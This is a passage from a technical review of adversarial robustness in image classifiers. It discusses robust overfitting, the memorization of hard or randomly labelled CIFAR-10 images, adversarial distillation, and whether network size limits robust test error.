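Comparing training and test images at the same radius avoids this ambiguity. During training on CIFAR-10, the largest gradient within the training radius fell around training images but rose around test images. Memorization would produce this pattern, although a patched version of an ordinary network would do far worse on the test images.

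Li and Li connect these measurements to the gap with a theorem that bounds the adversarial test loss by the adversarial training loss plus N^(−1/(d+2)) times a constant multiple of the average largest gradient around unseen inputs. With CIFAR-10's number of training images N and input dimension d, this factor is 0.996, and with a hundred times as many images it would be 0.995. The bound therefore gives almost no information about the benefit of more data. Li and Li also find that the gradient around unseen inputs and the gap grow together during training, but both grow with training time, so their correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

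### Random labels

Random labels are a cleaner test of memorization because there is no rule to learn. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that deep networks can memorize adversarial training examples with random labels. A network can therefore reach near-perfect robust training accuracy without learning any pattern that carries over to new images, as the theory of robust memorization predicts.

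Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, randomized only the labels of hard images. To find those images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated each network at the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy. They call a training image "unlearnable" if a ten-step PGD attack succeeds against all 60 networks, and "learnable" if it succeeds against none.

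| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

They then shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images, about a tenth of the training set, and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. It reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images. Its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels, including the late fall. The network had evidently learned nothing from the correct labels that it could use on unseen images.

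Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to the patched classifier. One network of about 11 million parameters follows a useful rule on most images and returns arbitrary labels in the balls around several thousand others. The arbitrary labels do no more damage than the true ones.

As a control, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, and robust test accuracy dropped considerably. They conclude that the learnable images contain the features needed for robustness. The control does not quite show this, because a wrong label on a typical image contradicts the correct labels of many similar images, so the drop in accuracy does not measure how much the right label would have helped. Removing images is a better test, and Lee and colleagues did this with hard images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then either dropped the hard images or continued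 with the full set. Dropping them raised test accuracy with ordinary training and raised robust test accuracy even more with adversarial training.

In the table, larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, which seems to support a role for size. Lee and Chung attribute this to their greater capacity to represent robust features. But the number of learnable images does not grow with size and is lowest for the largest network. Larger networks also seem to vary more from run to run, which by itself makes it rarer for all 60 to fail on the same image. In addition, the images counted are training images, which a larger network may already have begun to memorize by its best epoch. Having fewer unlearnable images therefore does not prove that a larger network would be robust on similar unseen images.

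### Robust test accuracy falls at fixed size

The late fall in robust test accuracy, which Rice and colleagues found on four data sets, directly tests the prediction about fixed size. The table gives their results for PGD training in the ℓ∞ norm, at radius 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other three data sets. The clean and robust errors were measured at the same two stages of training.

| Data set | Robust test error, best epoch | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, best epoch | Clean test error, end |
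|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

Late in training on the three smaller data sets, clean error falls slightly while robust error rises by 7 to 8 points, so the network moves further towards the CGRO pattern.

For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the best weights have about 43.2% robust test error and the final weights 51.4%. Both belong to the same architecture, so E is at most about 43.2%, and at least 8.2 points of the final error cannot be due to size. These figures are approximate because PGD can miss errors. The stopping epoch can be chosen almost as well with held-out training images, which avoids the cheating involved in choosing it by test error. When Rice and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-18 according to its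 error on 1,000 such images, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch.

They also tried other ways to avoid the fall, but none did better than stopping early. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to the fall, and their best epochs were worse. Penalizing large weights, masking part of each training image, and blending pairs of images gave final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%.

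Lee and Chung tracked which test images a ResNet-18 stopped classifying correctly under attack between its best epoch and the end of training. Averaged over ten seeds, 10.2% of the test images changed from correct to incorrect under attack and 3.3% changed the other way, a net loss of 6.9 points. The final network still classified more than 95% of the images in the first group correctly without perturbation, but its accuracy on them fell to nearly zero as the attack radius grew to 8/255.

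### Why the fall happens: two accounts of hard images

Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in robust test accuracy to the memorization of hard training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then tracked the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000. When the learning rate dropped after epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. Both changes were greater when the attack radius used in training was larger.

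Their explanation starts from how much each image influences the weights. In a linear classifier with logistic loss, the influence of an image with margin z is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z). If an attacker reduces the margin of a hard image from 1 to 0.5 and that of an easy image from 4 to 3.5, this factor rises from 0.27 to 0.38 for the hard image but only from 0.018 to 0.029 for the easy one. In absolute terms, the increase is about ten times as large for the hard image as for the easy one. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers, under conditions on the margins and the attack.

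In their account, hard images are atypical members of their class or have wrong labels. Lee and Chung instead define hardness relative to a network, and prove that a few hard images can spoil robustness on the others. Most inputs in their patch model carry a signal that the network can represent, but a few carry one that its filters cannot respond to by construction. When adversarial training excludes these few inputs, the robust test error on inputs with the ordinary signal vanishes. Including them raises that error to at least 1/2 − o(1), even if their number is only of the order of the logarithm of the patch length.

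The order of events explains why robust accuracy can peak first. The network learns the ordinary signal and then, having no other way to fit the remaining inputs, memorizes their noise. If α is the length of the signal, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of entries in a patch, the time to memorize noise divided by the time to learn the signal is of order

$$N\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt n}\Big)^{3},$$

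leaving out logarithms. For N = 200 and a signal 1.25 times as long as the noise in a patch, the ratio is about 390. Stopping anywhere in between keeps the signal and avoids the noise.

Lack of capacity reduces robustness indirectly here. The network is large enough to be robust on the test inputs, and it becomes robust if the few hard inputs are left out of the training set. When they are included, it fails because it is too small to fit them except by memorizing them. A limitation of the theorem is that the attacker may change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time, so the network is tested against an attack it was not trained on.

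If hardness depends mainly on size, larger networks should show a smaller late fall in robust test accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. Rice and colleagues measured a fall of 8.2 points at width 10 and 7.0 at width 20. Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 lost 6.9 points, less than the WideResNet-28-10 of Rice and colleagues, although the ResNet-18 has three times as many unlearnable images. The two experiments used somewhat different settings, but the number of unlearnable images does not determine the size of the fall. This is compatible with a theorem in which a handful of hard inputs is enough. It also means that moderately larger networks offer little protection, and Rice and colleagues found a significant fall at every width they tried.

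### Different training targets at fixed size

Changing what the network has to fit can remove most of the fall. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on perturbed images but tries to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher instead of the labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers using five distillation methods. One teacher is very confident on the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.059, and the other is very uncertain, with an entropy of 1.882. (For ten classes, the maximum is 2.303.) The students' results at the end of training, averaged over the five methods, were as follows:

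| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Student's clean test accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's robust test accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's robust generalization gap | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |
| Student's fall from its best epoch | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The student of the less robust teacher has 10 points higher robust test accuracy, and the gap between its robust training and test accuracy is smaller by almost half. The two students have about the same size and clean accuracy. The gap narrows partly because the uncertain teacher's student leaves many hard images unfitted, which lowers robust training accuracy to about 83%, from 96% with the confident teacher. But the higher robust test accuracy shows that the confident teacher's student had enough parameters to do much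 better than it did.

Lee and Chung use their theorem to explain the difference. According to the theorem, an uncertain teacher does not push the student to fit images that the student can only memorize. The teachers also differ in architecture and training, so their uncertainty on these images may not be the only cause. In a more controlled comparison, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell under plain PGD training and under a confident teacher, but stayed stable under an uncertain one.

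### More data at fixed size

Rice and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with 500,000 additional images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. The lowest robust test error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. However, the error fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1% at the end, so the gain depends on choosing a good epoch. At its best epoch, the ResNet-18 still had a lower error than their WideResNet-28-20 trained without extra data (41.8%), with only about a thirteenth as many parameters.

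This gain shows that network size was not what kept the ResNet-18 at 46.7%. The same architecture can reach 40.2% with different weights, so E is at most about 40.2%, but training on 50,000 images did not find those weights. The same argument applies to any improvement at fixed size, whether it comes from more data, earlier stopping or a better teacher, provided that the test images are new to the network.

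Lee and Chung list newer robust networks for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, including those below. Gowal and colleagues trained the three networks from 2021 on 100 million images from a generative model. The parameter counts follow from the architectures.

| Network | Year of the result | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2021 | 11 million | 87.35% | 58.50% |
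| WideResNet-28-10 | 2019 | 36 million | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 36 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2024 | 36 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WideResNet-28-10 gained 8.2 points between 2019 and 2024 without changing in size. Both the methods and the data improved, and the table does not show how much each contributed, but a bound on E does not depend on the reason for the gain. The 2024 version also beats the 2021 WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters. An earlier failure to exceed 60% with this architecture therefore did not show that it was too small.

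A larger network does improve robust accuracy when the data stay the same. Among the three networks from 2021, robust accuracy rises from 58.50% to 66.10% as the parameter count grows 24-fold. The two largest gains in the table thus have different but compatible sources. A larger network can make better use of the same images, perhaps because it can represent a better classifier or because training finds one more easily.

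The 73.71% in the last row is the scaling-law result from the opening section. Lee and Chung still described it as the state of the art in May 2026. Model size, data and compute all contributed to this result, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them. In the same study, moving from the 79-million-parameter network to the 366-million-parameter one raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points.

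### Errors closer to zero

None of these gains rules out a size limit at lower errors. Each one lowers the upper bound on E but leaves open how far below it E lies. If E were 25% for the ResNet-18, more data could still reduce its error from 46.7% to 40.2%, and perhaps to 30%, before size prevented further progress. The exponential lower bounds are also compatible with all the results in the table. With α = 0.1 and equally likely grid points, they guarantee a robust test error of at least 10% for every network below the threshold, and the best network on CIFAR-10 still has an error of 26.3%.

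If network size does become the limit, the error of a small network should level off as training data is added, while that of a larger network trained on the same data continues to fall. This pattern could also arise because the small network is harder to train, or because the larger network copes better with errors in generated images. If the errors of networks of all sizes levelled off together, the cause would more likely lie in the images, since people also misclassify many of the perturbed images that the best network still misclassifies.
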